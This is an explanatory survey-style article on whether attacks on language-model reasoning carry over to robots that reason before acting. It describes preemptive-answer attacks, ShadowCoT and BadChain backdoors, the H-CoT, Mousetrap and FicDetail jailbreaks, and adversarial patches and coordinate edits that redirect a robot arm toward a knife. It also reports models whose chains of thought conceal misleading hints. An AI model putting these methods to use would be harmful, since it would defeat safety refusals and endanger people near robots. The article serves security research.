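# Do attacks on language-model reasoning work on robots that reason before acting?

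## Robots that reason before acting, and the question of transfer

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. VLA models grew out of language models. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, puts the turning point in July 2023, when Google announced RT-2, a language model for text and images that it had trained to output robot actions directly. Later VLA models mostly keep that layout, in which a backbone (a large network already trained on pictures and text) feeds an action decoder, which turns the network's internal state into movements of the arm and gripper.

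Suppose a table holds an apple and a knife, and a user tells the robot to "pick up the apple". A plain VLA model takes the picture and the sentence and outputs a short stretch of movement. It repeats this with each new picture until the gripper holds the apple or time runs out. A reasoning VLA first generates a reasoning chain, which the literature on text models usually calls a chain-of-thought, and then outputs a movement. For the apple, the chain might be a short subtask in words, the corners of a box around the apple in the image, or a row of points for the gripper to follow. Some models reason without a readable chain. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) compares a model that reasons in text with one that refines a hidden numerical state over several rounds, and only the text model has wording for an attacker to corrupt.

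Developers add the chain because it seems to help robots cope with new scenes and tasks, and because an engineer can look at the box and see what the robot is about to reach for. But researchers have attacked the chain in text models, pushing them into wrong or harmful answers by manipulating the prompt context, which is all the text a model reads before and while it reasons, including its own earlier output. If the same attacks worked on the robot at the table, it might hand someone the knife. Researchers disagree about whether the attacks would transfer to robots.

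### From instruction to movement in two steps

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, a study of attacks on reasoning VLAs, write the process as two formulas. *O* stands for what the robot observes (chiefly the camera image), *I* for the user's instruction, *R* for the whole reasoning chain, *r* with a subscript for a single token of that chain, and *a* for the action:

$$r_t \sim P(r_t \mid r_{<t}, O, I)$$

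$$a \sim P(a \mid R, O, I)$$

The first line covers the reasoning. The model draws each token of the chain from a probability distribution that depends on the image, the instruction and the earlier tokens. An early mistake can therefore persist. For example, if the first coordinates of the box land on the knife, the rest will probably complete a box around the knife.

*O* and *I* appear again in the second line, which covers the movement, so the action depends directly on the picture and the instruction as well as on the chain. Even when the box encloses the knife, the word "apple" is still an input to the action step. The formula doesn't determine whether the arm goes to the knife or the apple. That depends on the model's coupling, which is how much the action changes when someone changes the reasoning chain and holds everything else fixed. With no coupling, the arm would still go to the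 apple whatever the chain contained.

An attacker can thus tamper with the instruction, the observation or the reasoning chain. A change to the instruction or observation may affect the robot's action through the chain, or it may affect the action step directly. This makes experiments harder to interpret, because when a robot fails after someone tampers with its instruction, faulty reasoning is not necessarily the cause.

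### What the attacker knows and what counts as success

Attacks differ in how much the attacker is assumed to know about the system. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attack as one where the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and a black-box attack as one where the attacker has little or no knowledge and may only be able to send inputs and see outputs. Gray-box attacks lie in between. For robots, the practical difference is access to the model's parameters and gradients. An adversarial patch is a printed or digital image area that changes the model's output when it is in view. A white-box attacker can compute one from the gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would shift the output, while a black-box attacker has to guess or use a patch computed on another model.

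White-box access is a strong assumption, and NIST gives worst-case testing as the main reason for studying it. But the assumption is plausible for robots. Huang, Zhu and colleagues point out that practitioners commonly fine-tune publicly released VLA models, so an attacker can download a model closely related to the target.

In these experiments, the success rate is the percentage of trials in which the robot completes the user's task. The attack success rate is the percentage in which the attacker achieves their goal, which studies define differently. Huang, Zhu and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the simulator confirms that the robot completed the task the attacker chose. Under this definition, an arm that freezes or knocks the apple onto the floor lowers the success rate without raising the attack success rate.

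Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation*, define attack success much more loosely than *TRAP* does. Their attack success rate is the share of malicious inputs that get past the system's safeguards, and a separate task success rate is the share of those inputs that the robot carries out. In their trial on a real robot arm, 18 of 20 malicious instructions got past the safeguards and the arm carried out 12. The attack success rate is 90% by their definition but would be 60% by *TRAP*'s, so such percentages mean little without their definitions.

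Most of the trials take place in simulation, mainly on two test suites for robot manipulation. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) provides 130 simulated tasks for studying how robots carry knowledge from one task to the next. Three groups of ten tasks vary the spatial arrangement, the objects and the goal respectively, and the other hundred tasks mix all three. The simulator checks success with simple logical conditions, such as whether one object is in or on another. The group that varies the goal, LIBERO-Goal, is especially useful for studying attacks on reasoning because its ten tasks share the same objects in the same arrangement, so the robot cannot work out what to do from the image alone. In a scene that suits only one task, a model might act correctly even if its instruction and its reasoning chain were both corrupted.

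Current models do very well on LIBERO when they are not under attack. *Rephrase Before You Act* (Cui, 2026) reports that the VLA model π0.5 succeeds 93.6% of the time on tasks covered by its fine-tuning, and 97.8% when a language model rewords the instructions first. With a baseline that high, a large drop under attack is hard to attribute to the model's ordinary errors.

SimplerEnv, the other suite, is designed as a substitute for testing on real robots. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) simulated two common physical set-ups, the Google Robot and the WidowX arm, and ran the same models in simulation and on the real robots. Over roughly 1,500 episodes, simulated and real performance correlated strongly. They aimed to rank the models correctly, not to reproduce each real success rate exactly, and the paired runs tested ordinary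 manipulation, not behavior under attack. A patch that works in SimplerEnv may still fail when it is printed and viewed under real lighting by a moving camera. *E-TTS* (2026) uses the suite to test three reasoning models on tasks such as lifting a can or putting a carrot on a plate. The paper describes two SimplerEnv modes, one that matches the look of the real scene and one that varies lighting, textures and distracting objects.

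Papers that use the same suite may also test different tasks. The standard scenes contain few objects, but an attack that steers the robot toward the wrong object needs a second object in the scene. Huang, Zhu and colleagues therefore built their own tasks on top of both suites. Each task includes the object the user wants and the one the attacker wants.

### Two opposed conjectures

In an appendix to *TRAP*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues review attacks on language-model reasoning and conclude that these "may not directly transfer" to reasoning VLAs. They give two reasons.

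One reason these attacks may not transfer to robots is the form of the reasoning chain. Attacks on text models mostly work by manipulating the prompt context to steer a long stretch of reasoning. A robot's chain is typically more structured and refers to things in the scene, for example through a box around a target object or a predicted path. The four coordinates of a box around an apple contain little reasoning for a misleading argument to influence. This seems right, but it applies to some robots more than others. One of the three models in *TRAP* writes its subtasks in ordinary words, so its chain differs much less from a chatbot's.

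The other reason for doubt comes from earlier work on a system called ECoT-Lite, which Huang, Zhu and colleagues cite. It suggests that reasoning helps VLA models mainly during training, by improving the internal representations they learn, and less by adding useful steps when the robot acts. If so, corrupting the chain at run time might not achieve much. That doesn't necessarily follow, though, because a model could owe most of its skill to having trained on reasoning and still follow whatever box it has just drawn. *TRAP* is evidence that some models do, since its patches redirect robots by way of the chain. Huang, Zhu and colleagues limit their doubt to attacks made for language models, and they did not test it. Their experiments include no text attacks because their attacker is not allowed to change the instruction.

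Huang, Yang and colleagues suggest the opposite in their discussion section. They attack language-model planners, which take a request in words and respond with a list of ready-made commands, such as moving to a place or picking up an object. The attack breaks a harmful aim into steps that each look innocent, and it exploits the planner's poor ability to predict what the steps will do when a robot carries them out in order. They note that more advanced systems, including VLA models, still rely on a language-model backbone for semantic reasoning, and "hypothesize that they may exhibit similar vulnerabilities". They leave investigating this to future work.

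A robot that keeps a backbone may not keep its weaknesses, because training the backbone to move an arm changes it. The burden of proof would still seem to fall on whoever thinks a weakness disappears, but Cui gives a reason to doubt that the backbone's properties survive. On that evidence, VLA models do not inherit the robustness to wording of the vision-language models they come from. With no attacker involved, π0.5 turned on a simulated stove in every trial when the instruction was "switch on the stove" but in only 2% of trials when it was "switch on the hot plate".

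This sensitivity to wording could help either attackers or defenders. A model that a harmless synonym can derail looks easy to sabotage with text. But it may also fail to follow a carefully written deception, in which case it would break without doing what the attacker wanted. Having the same backbone is therefore not enough to predict how a robot will respond to a given text.

The two teams also describe somewhat different problems. Huang, Zhu and colleagues are concerned with attacks that hijack a reasoning chain, while Huang, Yang and colleagues are concerned with a planner that fails to foresee physical consequences, which could happen even if its reasoning chain is not corrupted. Both conjectures could be true.

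Some of the literature groups attacks on text models with attacks on robots. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, lists two attacks under the heading "CoT Hijacking". H-CoT inserts adversarial steps into a text model's reasoning to lead it to harmful conclusions. Altered Thoughts swaps the names of objects in a VLA model's reasoning, which makes the robot worse at its task. The heading is fair because both attacks corrupt a chain of thought, but they differ in aim and content, and listing them together is not evidence that either would work on the other's target.

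### Three meanings of "transfer"

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "transfer." Its settled meaning in machine-learning security, which NIST also uses, is that an attacker crafts an attack on one model and then uses it on another. The question of whether attacks on language-model reasoning "work on" robots can refer to this kind of transfer, but it can also mean two other things.

*Unchanged transfer*, the sense closest to the technical use, means using an attack text made for a language model on an embodied model without changing it. *Adapted transfer* keeps the idea of the attack but redesigns its content or delivery for the robot. *Shared weakness* is a claim about the models rather than any particular attack, namely that language models and embodied models both fail when their reasoning chain is corrupted, whatever the cause.

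Suppose an attacker takes text that reliably derails a chatbot's reasoning and adds it to the instruction "pick up the apple" for the robot at the table. The robot's reasoning chain consists of box coordinates, and in this example the text doesn't affect them. The robot still places the box around the apple and grips the apple, so the attack has failed to transfer unchanged.

Now suppose an engineer leaves the instruction and the image alone but overwrites the coordinates so that the box encloses the knife, and the arm goes to the knife. Although the chatbot's attack failed on this robot, the robot has the same weakness, since a false chain produces a false result. An attacker who learned this would have good reason to try adapted transfer, for instance with a patch on the table that makes the model itself draw the wrong box. The patch might still fail, because a model that acts on a corrupted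 chain can be hard to corrupt from outside.

The reverse could also happen. The chatbot passage might send the arm to the knife while the box in the reasoning chain stays around the apple, because the instruction also feeds directly into the action step. The attack would then have transferred unchanged, but without working through the robot's reasoning. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter has to record both the chain and the arm's movement.

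## How attacks on language-model reasoning work

*Safety in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, covers attacks that lengthen a text model's reasoning to waste time or cut it short, attacks that make its answer wrong, and jailbreaks, which get it to answer harmful requests despite its safety training. An attacker can target the reasoning by putting a wrong answer in the prompt, planting faulty reasoning in the model during training, or interfering with the reasoning the model uses to decide whether to refuse.

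### A wrong answer before the reasoning begins

In a Preemptive Answer attack, a term that Rongwu Xu, Zehan Qi and Wei Xu introduced in 2024, the attacker puts a wrong answer in the prompt before the model starts to reason. This takes only a line of text. If the attack works, the model writes a chain of reasoning that leads to the wrong answer and then gives that answer.

In an invented example, a shop has 4 boxes of 12 pencils and sells 9, and a user asks how many are left. A model normally multiplies 4 by 12 to get 48, subtracts 9 and answers 39. If the prompt also contains a remark that the answer is 57, the model may still get 48 but then add the 9, perhaps explaining that 9 more pencils were delivered. Each calculation is correct, but the remark has changed which operation the model picks, because subtracting would not give 57.

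The suggestion, like a robot's instruction, is an input to both the chain and the final step, so it can affect the answer through the chain or directly. There is evidence that it often does so directly, and that the model then writes the chain to fit an answer it has already settled on. In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso trained simple classifiers on models' internal activations from just before the chain began, and these could often predict the answer. *post hoc reasoning in chain of thought*, a blog post, describes an experiment that pushed the activations of Google's small open model Gemma-2 9B toward a wrong answer. Both the reasoning and the answer changed, and the model sometimes invented supporting facts, much like the delivery of pencils.

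Recent models vary a great deal in how often they follow misleading hints. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) reports a test in which Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini answered medical questions that came with a hint. When the hint pointed to a wrong answer, Claude followed it 80% of the time, ChatGPT 74% and Gemini 85%, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these cases and ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did, so someone reading the chain of thought would often have had no sign of what had gone wrong.

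But *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) reports an average loss of only 3% in accuracy when the misleading text was a false claim from a supposed expert. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, lost 17%, while the frontier models were largely unaffected. DeepSeek V3.2's output, for instance, identified the claim as false and continued with the right calculation. A likely reason for the gap between the two studies is that a model can check a calculation against the question, whereas a medical question may depend on a fact it doesn't contain. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) offers some support for this. Models followed the misleading suggestion more often on questions they had already got wrong without it, and writing out the reasoning protected correct answers better than incorrect ones, though models still sometimes abandoned a right answer.

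Being good at the task is also not much of a defense. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), a model's resistance to a user's wrong suggestion was only weakly related to how well it reasoned without one. Although DeepSeek V3.2 had resisted false experts very well, both it and Qwen 3.5 Plus became highly vulnerable in this study when the wrong answer came with a justification that another model had written. Gemini 3 Flash was the most resistant.

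The most relevant of these results for robots concern images. *Geometric Parrots* (October 2026) tests vision-language models on spatial and physical questions that range from what is plainly visible to what a model has to work out. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Inkling deferred to a wrong claim 57–78% of the time on every kind of question. GPT-5.6 Sol deferred about 20% of the time on the visible questions and 53% on the hardest, and Gemini 3.8 Flash never deferred more than 13% of the time. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which also tests models that take images, finds similar rates of deference in the reasoning chain and in the answer. So the wrong claim usually appears in the reasoning, which is consistent with both routes to the answer and doesn't by itself show which one a model took.

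### What a model does with a wrong step

To find out whether the answer depends on the chain, an experimenter has to change the chain but not the question. This test is the text-model counterpart of measuring a robot's coupling. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took problems that a model had solved correctly, altered one step of its solution, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue from there. In the pencil problem, this could mean changing 48 to 46. The model might then ignore the change and answer 39, notice and correct the mistake, or continue from 46 and answer 37.

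Gemma-2 9B followed the altered step to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The figure was 22.3% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. These figures are not quite comparable, because the GSM8K edits changed numbers or operations and the others changed arguments. Jia and Mu therefore also tested misleading arguments on GSM8K, which succeeded 6.5% of the time, and changed numbers in the hard arithmetic problems of BIG-Bench Hard, which succeeded 64.5% of the time. Success depended far more on how hard the task was for the model than on the kind of error inserted.

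The same pattern appeared in Llama 3.1 8B. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had learned to reason from a larger reasoning model, followed errors less often in every test.

*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at how reasoning models recover from errors. The researchers inserted arithmetic errors into the reasoning chains of three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models and Qwen3-4B. In one case, the chain contained "3+4=6" and reached $20, but the model then gave the correct answer, $18. On GSM8K problems, the DeepSeek models gave a correct answer after an uncorrected chain in 55–78% of cases and openly corrected the error in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B openly corrected the error more often, in 42.7% of GSM8K problems and 81.9% of a harder set.

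Phan and colleagues hid the question in one version of the test, and the models still gave correct answers after corrupted chains. In that version, the models could not have ignored the chain and solved the problem again from the question. They conclude that the models detect the error internally without writing anything about it.

The models recovered far less often from errors they had made themselves than from inserted ones. On unaltered GSM8K problems, the 8B DeepSeek model got both the reasoning chain and the answer wrong in 15.6% of cases, and reached a right answer from a wrong chain in only 1.9%. The comparison is imperfect because a model's own errors tend to occur on problems that are hard for it. Still, a Preemptive Answer attack gets the model to write the faulty steps itself, so the model's ability to repair inserted errors may overstate how well it resists that attack.

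Models that reason about images also sometimes give answers that do not match their reasoning. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) describes tests in which vision-language models received either a misleading start to their reasoning or a wrong caption for the picture. Several models stayed accurate, but after a misleading start, many of the correct answers did not match the reasoning that preceded them. After a wrong caption, the models often answered correctly by ignoring the caption.

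An attack can work without a false answer or a false step. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models sixty graduate economics problems, with and without a passage that looked relevant but had no bearing on the solution. The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. Models that reason by default lost as much accuracy as models that cannot reason. The final answer still followed from the stated reasoning about as often as it did without the passage, so the damage seems to occur early, when the model classifies the problem. Checking the arithmetic may not reveal a badly chosen method, as in the pencils example, where 48 plus 9 does equal 57.

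### Reasoning steps corrupted by a backdoor

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that an attacker builds into a system. It stays inactive until a particular input, called the trigger, appears. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) distinguishes backdoors that act entirely through the prompt from those planted in training. The best-known prompt backdoor, BadChain (January 2024), puts corrupted worked examples into the prompt. It had a 97% success rate on GPT-4, then a leading model.

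*ShadowCoT* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack of the other kind. It alters about 0.15% of a model's parameters so that a trigger phrase in an otherwise ordinary question leads the model to reason wrongly. The model writes a fluent chain of reasoning with one or more wrong steps, then an answer that fits them. Given the pencil problem, it might add the 9 even though nobody had mentioned 57. Without the trigger, the model behaves almost normally, with an average accuracy of 88.8%, compared with 89.1% before the tampering.

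In their main experiment, Zhao, Wu and colleagues tested four open models with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters (LLaMA-2, Falcon, Mistral and a distilled DeepSeek-R1) on four sets of problems in arithmetic, algebra, formal logic and common sense. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered questions with a wrong final answer, and the hijacking success rate, which is the share in which a given reasoning step is wrong. The highest attack success rate was 94.4%, for Mistral on algebra, with a hijacking success rate of 89.7%. The attack success rate includes wrong answers the model would have given anyway, but Mistral got only about 11% of the algebra questions wrong before the attack, so ordinary errors explain little of the result.

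The two measures differ when the answer is wrong although every reasoning step is right, which Zhao, Wu and colleagues call shortcutting. In these cases, the trigger acted directly on the answer. Shortcutting was more common on simple arithmetic than on formal logic. When the reasoning did go wrong, it was more likely to do so in later steps, so a longer chain gives this attack more opportunity to corrupt the reasoning. In Mistral, the hijacking rate rose from 75.6% at the first step to 91.2% at the fifth.

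ShadowCoT was also hard to detect. Three detection methods caught an average of 11.7% of its outputs, compared with 42.3% of BadChain's. But the backdoor transferred poorly to other kinds of problems. A Mistral model with a backdoor trained on one set of problems had an attack success rate of only 21–33% on the other three sets, even in plain text.

A backdoor in the reasoning doesn't always work so well either. *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated* (2025) describes a stealthier backdoor spread over several intermediate steps of the chain. Planting it was feasible, but getting it to produce the attacker's intended result was "surprisingly difficult". ShadowCoT's goal was easier to meet because any wrong answer counted as a success. Other researchers have planted backdoors in planners for robots, where the attacker usually wants a specific action.

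### Reasoning about whether to refuse

Some reasoning models use their chain of thought to decide whether to answer a request. H-CoT, Mousetrap and FicDetail are jailbreaks aimed at these models. The attacker sends a harmful request, the model's reasoning either ends in compliance or never reaches a refusal, and the model writes harmful text.

H-CoT exploits models that display their reasoning. An attacker reads how a model reasons about safety and uses that text against it. *H-CoT* (Kuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the attack on OpenAI's o1 and o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, using dangerous requests presented as educational ones. Refusal rates fell from 98%, o1's starting level, to below 2%. The test set was small, with 50 questions in ten categories, according to Cyber Security News' *Research Jailbreaked OpenAI o1/o3, DeepSeek-R1, & Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking Models*.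 The attack made less difference to DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini, which often gave harmful answers without it.

The Mousetrap attack exploits a reasoning model's tendency to continue a long series of steps once it has started, even if they lead to something it would refuse when asked plainly. *A Mousetrap* (2025) reports success rates of 96% on o1-mini, 86% on Claude Sonnet and 98% on Gemini's reasoning model, using the study's own set of harmful requests. On three public sets, the rates for Claude Sonnet were between 86% and 94%.

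FicDetail came out of a theoretical argument about whether reasoning makes jailbreaks less harmful. Lu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Really Reduce Harmfulness from Jailbreaking?*, start from the observation that earlier jailbreaks mostly failed against reasoning models. They define the harmfulness of a text *T* as

$$H(T) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} f(P^{(k)})\, h(P^{(k)})$$

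where each *P* is one of the *K* topics in the text, *f* is how harmful the topic is and *h* is how much detail the text gives about it. The expected harm from an attack is then

$$H_p = V \times H_{p,\Gamma_1}$$

Here *V* is the fraction of outputs that people would consider dangerous among those the model considers safe, and the second factor is the average harm of those dangerous outputs. Reasoning lowers *V*, because the model has more chances to recognize a harmful request, but it also makes the outputs more detailed. If reasoning halved *V* and tripled the average harm, expected harm would rise by half.

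The mathematical result depends heavily on its assumptions. Lu and colleagues assume that the outputs a round of reasoning rules out are more often dangerous than those the model would have allowed overall, and the fall in *V* follows almost immediately. They also assume that detail increases. The experiment is more persuasive. FicDetail, which exploits a model's readiness to elaborate over several turns of conversation, got o1, QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 to answer nearly 100% of the harmful requests in a standard set.

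Somewhat newer models had similar problems. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates of 94–100% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini, Grok 3 mini and Claude 4 Sonnet. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the percentages are more useful for understanding how the attacks work than for predicting how today's models would respond.

### What the attacks need

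None of these studies removed the conditions an attack needs one at a time, so the entries below are inferences from how each attack works. The last condition concerns when an attack's output does harm. Dangerous instructions can do harm as soon as someone has them, but a wrong answer does harm only when a person or machine acts on it, although the experiments count it as a success as soon as the model gives it.

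| Condition | Preemptive Answer attacks | ShadowCoT | H-CoT, Mousetrap and FicDetail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker can write into the prompt context | Yes | For the trigger only; the attacker must also alter the model | Yes |
| The chain is long and free in form | No, but it leaves more steps to bend | Yes, for corrupting the steps | Yes for H-CoT and Mousetrap; FicDetail needs a long, detailed output |
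| The model computes its answer from the chain | No, the suggestion can act directly | Partly, because of shortcutting | Yes for H-CoT and Mousetrap, where the answer is the decision to comply |
| There is a refusal to overcome | No | No | Yes |
| The harm is complete once the text exists | No | No | Yes |

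## What a robot's reasoning contains

H-CoT and Mousetrap both depend on a long, free-form reasoning chain and on a refusal that the attack can overcome. Whether a robot has either depends on what its model generates before the robot moves. Some reasoning VLAs write a few hundred tokens of English per step, others output little more than the coordinates of a box's corners, and a few generate only numbers that people cannot interpret.

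### Reasoning in words

Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced the wordiest of these formats, Embodied Chain-of-Thought (ECoT), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They trained OpenVLA, an open VLA model, to write the same six items in a fixed order before it outputs an action. The model rewords the task, lists a plan, picks the current subtask, names the next small movement (such as "move left"), gives the gripper's position in the image, and lists the objects in view with a bounding box for each.

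A full chain takes about 350 tokens, compared with the 7 that OpenVLA needs without reasoning. To save time, Zawalski and colleagues kept the high-level parts of the chain, such as the plan, for five steps before the model generated them again.

In one failed trial by Zawalski and colleagues, a robot was told to pick up a screwdriver. The model labeled a hammer as the screwdriver in its chain of reasoning, and the arm reached for the hammer. The wrong label may not have caused the reach. Nobody had edited the chain, and the model may have mistaken the hammer for a screwdriver before it wrote anything, which would explain both errors. The researchers also caution that a model could write one plan and act on another.

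*DeepThinkVLA* (Yin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a much shorter text. The model writes a brief paragraph on where the relevant objects are and what should happen next. It then outputs ten time steps of movement (70 numbers for LIBERO) in a single pass, with access to the image, the instruction and the paragraph it wrote. It learned this style from annotations written by a larger vision-language model and limited to 50 words.

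Yin and colleagues also ran keyword checks on 1,000 chains that the trained model generated while controlling a simulated robot. All but one mentioned an object in the scene, but only 38% explicitly linked the goal to the next step. The checks measured the wording of the chains, not the quality of the reasoning. Yin and colleagues describe the chains as mainly statements of the next subgoal, with no explicit branching, such as what to do if a grasp fails. Such chains have few of the intermediate steps that attacks on text models corrupt.

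InstructVLA, one of the three models in *TRAP*, writes out subtasks in words. According to Huang, Zhu and colleagues, it then combines this text with the original image and instruction to predict an internal code for the action, which an action decoder turns into continuous movement. They class InstructVLA as hierarchical, meaning that a planner generates the reasoning chain and a lower-level policy carries it out. In an integrated design, such as ECoT, one model does both jobs. InstructVLA is a borderline case because its planner and policy are two modes of the same model.

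This difference in design could matter to an attacker. If a planner passes only a subtask to a separate policy, and an attacker changes it in transit from "pick up the apple" to "pick up the knife", the policy has no other record of what the user wanted. An integrated model still has the original instruction, and so does InstructVLA.

*Alpamayo-R1* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes a driving model that reasons in words before acting. Its inputs are images from several cameras, the car's recent motion and, optionally, text such as a navigation command. The model writes a short explanation of its next driving decision. An action decoder then uses the images, the motion and the explanation to produce a trajectory of 64 points, a tenth of a second apart.

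Each explanation in the training data gives at most one decision about speed and one about steering, from a list of 15 that includes yielding and changing lanes. The causes have no such list, so an annotator could cite a pedestrian, a traffic light, roadworks or anything else in view that influenced the decision. The causes therefore seem more exposed to methods borrowed from text attacks, because a false reason for stopping fits into the explanation as easily as a true one. This is an inference from the format, though, as NVIDIA's paper is about driving performance.

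### Boxes, depth and paths

GraspVLA, another of the models in *TRAP*, generates spatial data instead of sentences. It takes an instruction and two camera views, then generates boxes around the target object, followed by a grasp pose, which specifies how the gripper should take hold of the object. The action decoder uses the boxes and the pose along with the original inputs.

The third model is MolmoAct, whose developers deliberately avoided reasoning in language. Lee, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *MolmoAct*, argue that describing a three-dimensional movement in words loses much of the spatial detail. Their model first generates 100 depth tokens, which together summarize how far away each part of the scene is. It then generates a path of one to five points in the image, starting from the gripper's current position, with coordinates from 0 to 255. The action tokens come last. With *d* for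 the depth tokens, *τ* for the path, and *O*, *I* and *a* for the observation, instruction and action as before, the process is

$$p(d, \tau, a \mid O, I) = p(d \mid O, I)\; p(\tau \mid O, I, d)\; p(a \mid O, I, d, \tau)$$

An error in the depth tokens can therefore spread to the path and the action, while an error in the path can affect only the action. Huang, Zhu and colleagues did not attack the depth tokens because these describe the scene regardless of the task. The path depends on whether the robot is fetching the apple or the knife. The goal is therefore mostly contained in the path's few points, although the whole chain has more than 100 tokens.

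MolmoAct also lets a user steer the arm by drawing a line on the camera image. In this mode the model predicts an action directly from the marked image and the instruction. Lee and colleagues found drawn lines more reliable than language commands, which can be ambiguous. This matters to an attacker because the model has learned to follow marks in its camera image, although a line drawn on a digital image is easier to control than one taped to a table.

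### Designs from 2026

MolmoAct's successor, MolmoAct2, keeps the depth tokens but makes reasoning optional by putting it in a separate variant, MolmoAct2-Think. Fang, Duan and colleagues (2026) argue in *MolmoAct2* that earlier reasoning models were too slow for real-time control because they had to generate hundreds of tokens, or whole predicted images, before each action. MolmoAct2-Think predicts new depth tokens only for the parts of the scene that have changed, so a wrong token for a part where nothing moves could presumably stay in the chain for many steps.

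Other teams have removed readable reasoning from the control loop. *VisualThink-VLA* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extracts four kinds of visual cue: object locations, edges, recent motion and spatial relations. At each step a small network selects the useful cues and feeds them to OpenVLA as learned internal states. On BridgeData V2, a collection of real robot recordings, a step took 0.367 seconds, compared with 8.377 seconds for ECoT.

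Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026) argue in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* that language is too coarse for control. A step such as "complete the first subtask" covers many short movements and gives little guidance about the one needed now. Their model instead generates a small set of vectors (lists of numbers) before it acts and reuses them for all the movements in that stretch of the task. It never turns the vectors into text, so an attacker has no written name or coordinate to replace.

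Wu and colleagues, however, trained the vectors so that a second copy of the model could use them. Someone who can write to a robot's internal state might therefore record vectors on one copy and insert them into another. The second copy in training was a running average of the first, so this transfer might not work between models trained separately.

The model in *VLA-Thinker* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) writes text and can zoom in on part of the camera image, add the crop to its context and continue reasoning before it acts. Of the formats described here, this is the closest to a chatbot that uses tools. Because new material from the scene can enter partway through the reasoning, a small printed label that had no effect in the full image might have one in a close-up.

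### The apple task in three formats

In this example, the apple lies to the left of the knife on the table, and the gripper starts above and between them. The coordinates below are invented and use MolmoAct's scale from 0 to 255, with the horizontal coordinate first. The box gives the left, top, right and bottom edges. For simplicity, the path ends when the gripper reaches the object.

| Format | Chain for the apple | Smallest change that points to the knife |
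|---|---|---|
| Sentence | Move to the apple | Move to the **knife** |
| Box | 60, 120, 90, 150 | **160**, 120, **190**, 150 |
| Path | (128, 40), (110, 70), (90, 105), (75, 135) | (128, 40), (**145**, 70), (**160**, 105), (**175**, 135) |

Changing the target from the apple to the knife requires one new word in the sentence and two new numbers in the box. Moving only the box's right edge from 90 to 190 would produce a wide box around both objects, centered on the bare table between them. If the knife were also nearer or farther away than the apple, all four numbers would have to change.

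To send the arm toward the knife from the start, the attacker has to move the path's earlier points as well as its endpoint. MolmoAct generates a new path at every step, so if only the endpoint were changed, the arm would set off toward the apple and the model would replace the path before the arm reached the edited point.

ECoT's chain repeats the object's name in several places and attaches a bounding box to it, which allows a different kind of edit. If an attacker changed the name only in the subtask, the chain would contradict itself. The attacker could instead leave every sentence unchanged and label the box around the knife "apple", which is the same kind of error as the mislabeled hammer. Anyone who read only the plan and the subtask would find nothing wrong.

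Whether the arm would follow any of these edits depends on the model's coupling.

### How far the format protects a robot

Jailbreaks such as H-CoT and Mousetrap have the least to attack, because none of the formats above includes a step for deciding whether to refuse. This is an inference from the formats, not a test result. It offers little reassurance, because a robot that never considers refusing may carry out a plainly stated harmful instruction.

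Role-play attacks are also probably hard to use against a model that can't hold a conversation. Zawalski and colleagues report that both OpenVLA and ECoT lost the ability to answer questions conversationally when they were fine-tuned on robot data. However, a version of ECoT trained on ordinary image-and-text data alongside the robot data could still chat, so this protection depends on how the developer trained the model.

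The length of a robot's reasoning chain is easy to measure, but its effect on attacks has to be inferred. A short chain would give ShadowCoT fewer steps to corrupt, but it would do little to stop a Preemptive Answer attack, which can bypass the chain.

There is also some evidence that the form is nearly fixed. Only one of the 1,000 chains that Yin and colleagues checked had a formatting error, and half of the 1,000 came from runs in which they had restricted how the robot's joints could move. However, they did not test hostile text, and a model that writes in words can in principle write any words. More importantly, a chain in the correct form can still be false, for example if it contains "Move to the knife" when the robot should move to the apple.

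Box coordinates can't state a misleading argument, but the argument can have an effect without appearing in the chain. The backbone processes the whole instruction before it generates the first coordinate, so a false claim that the apple is the object on the right could shift the box. The models in *Geometric Parrots* deferred to false claims, which makes this route plausible, but they answered questions and did not control robot arms.

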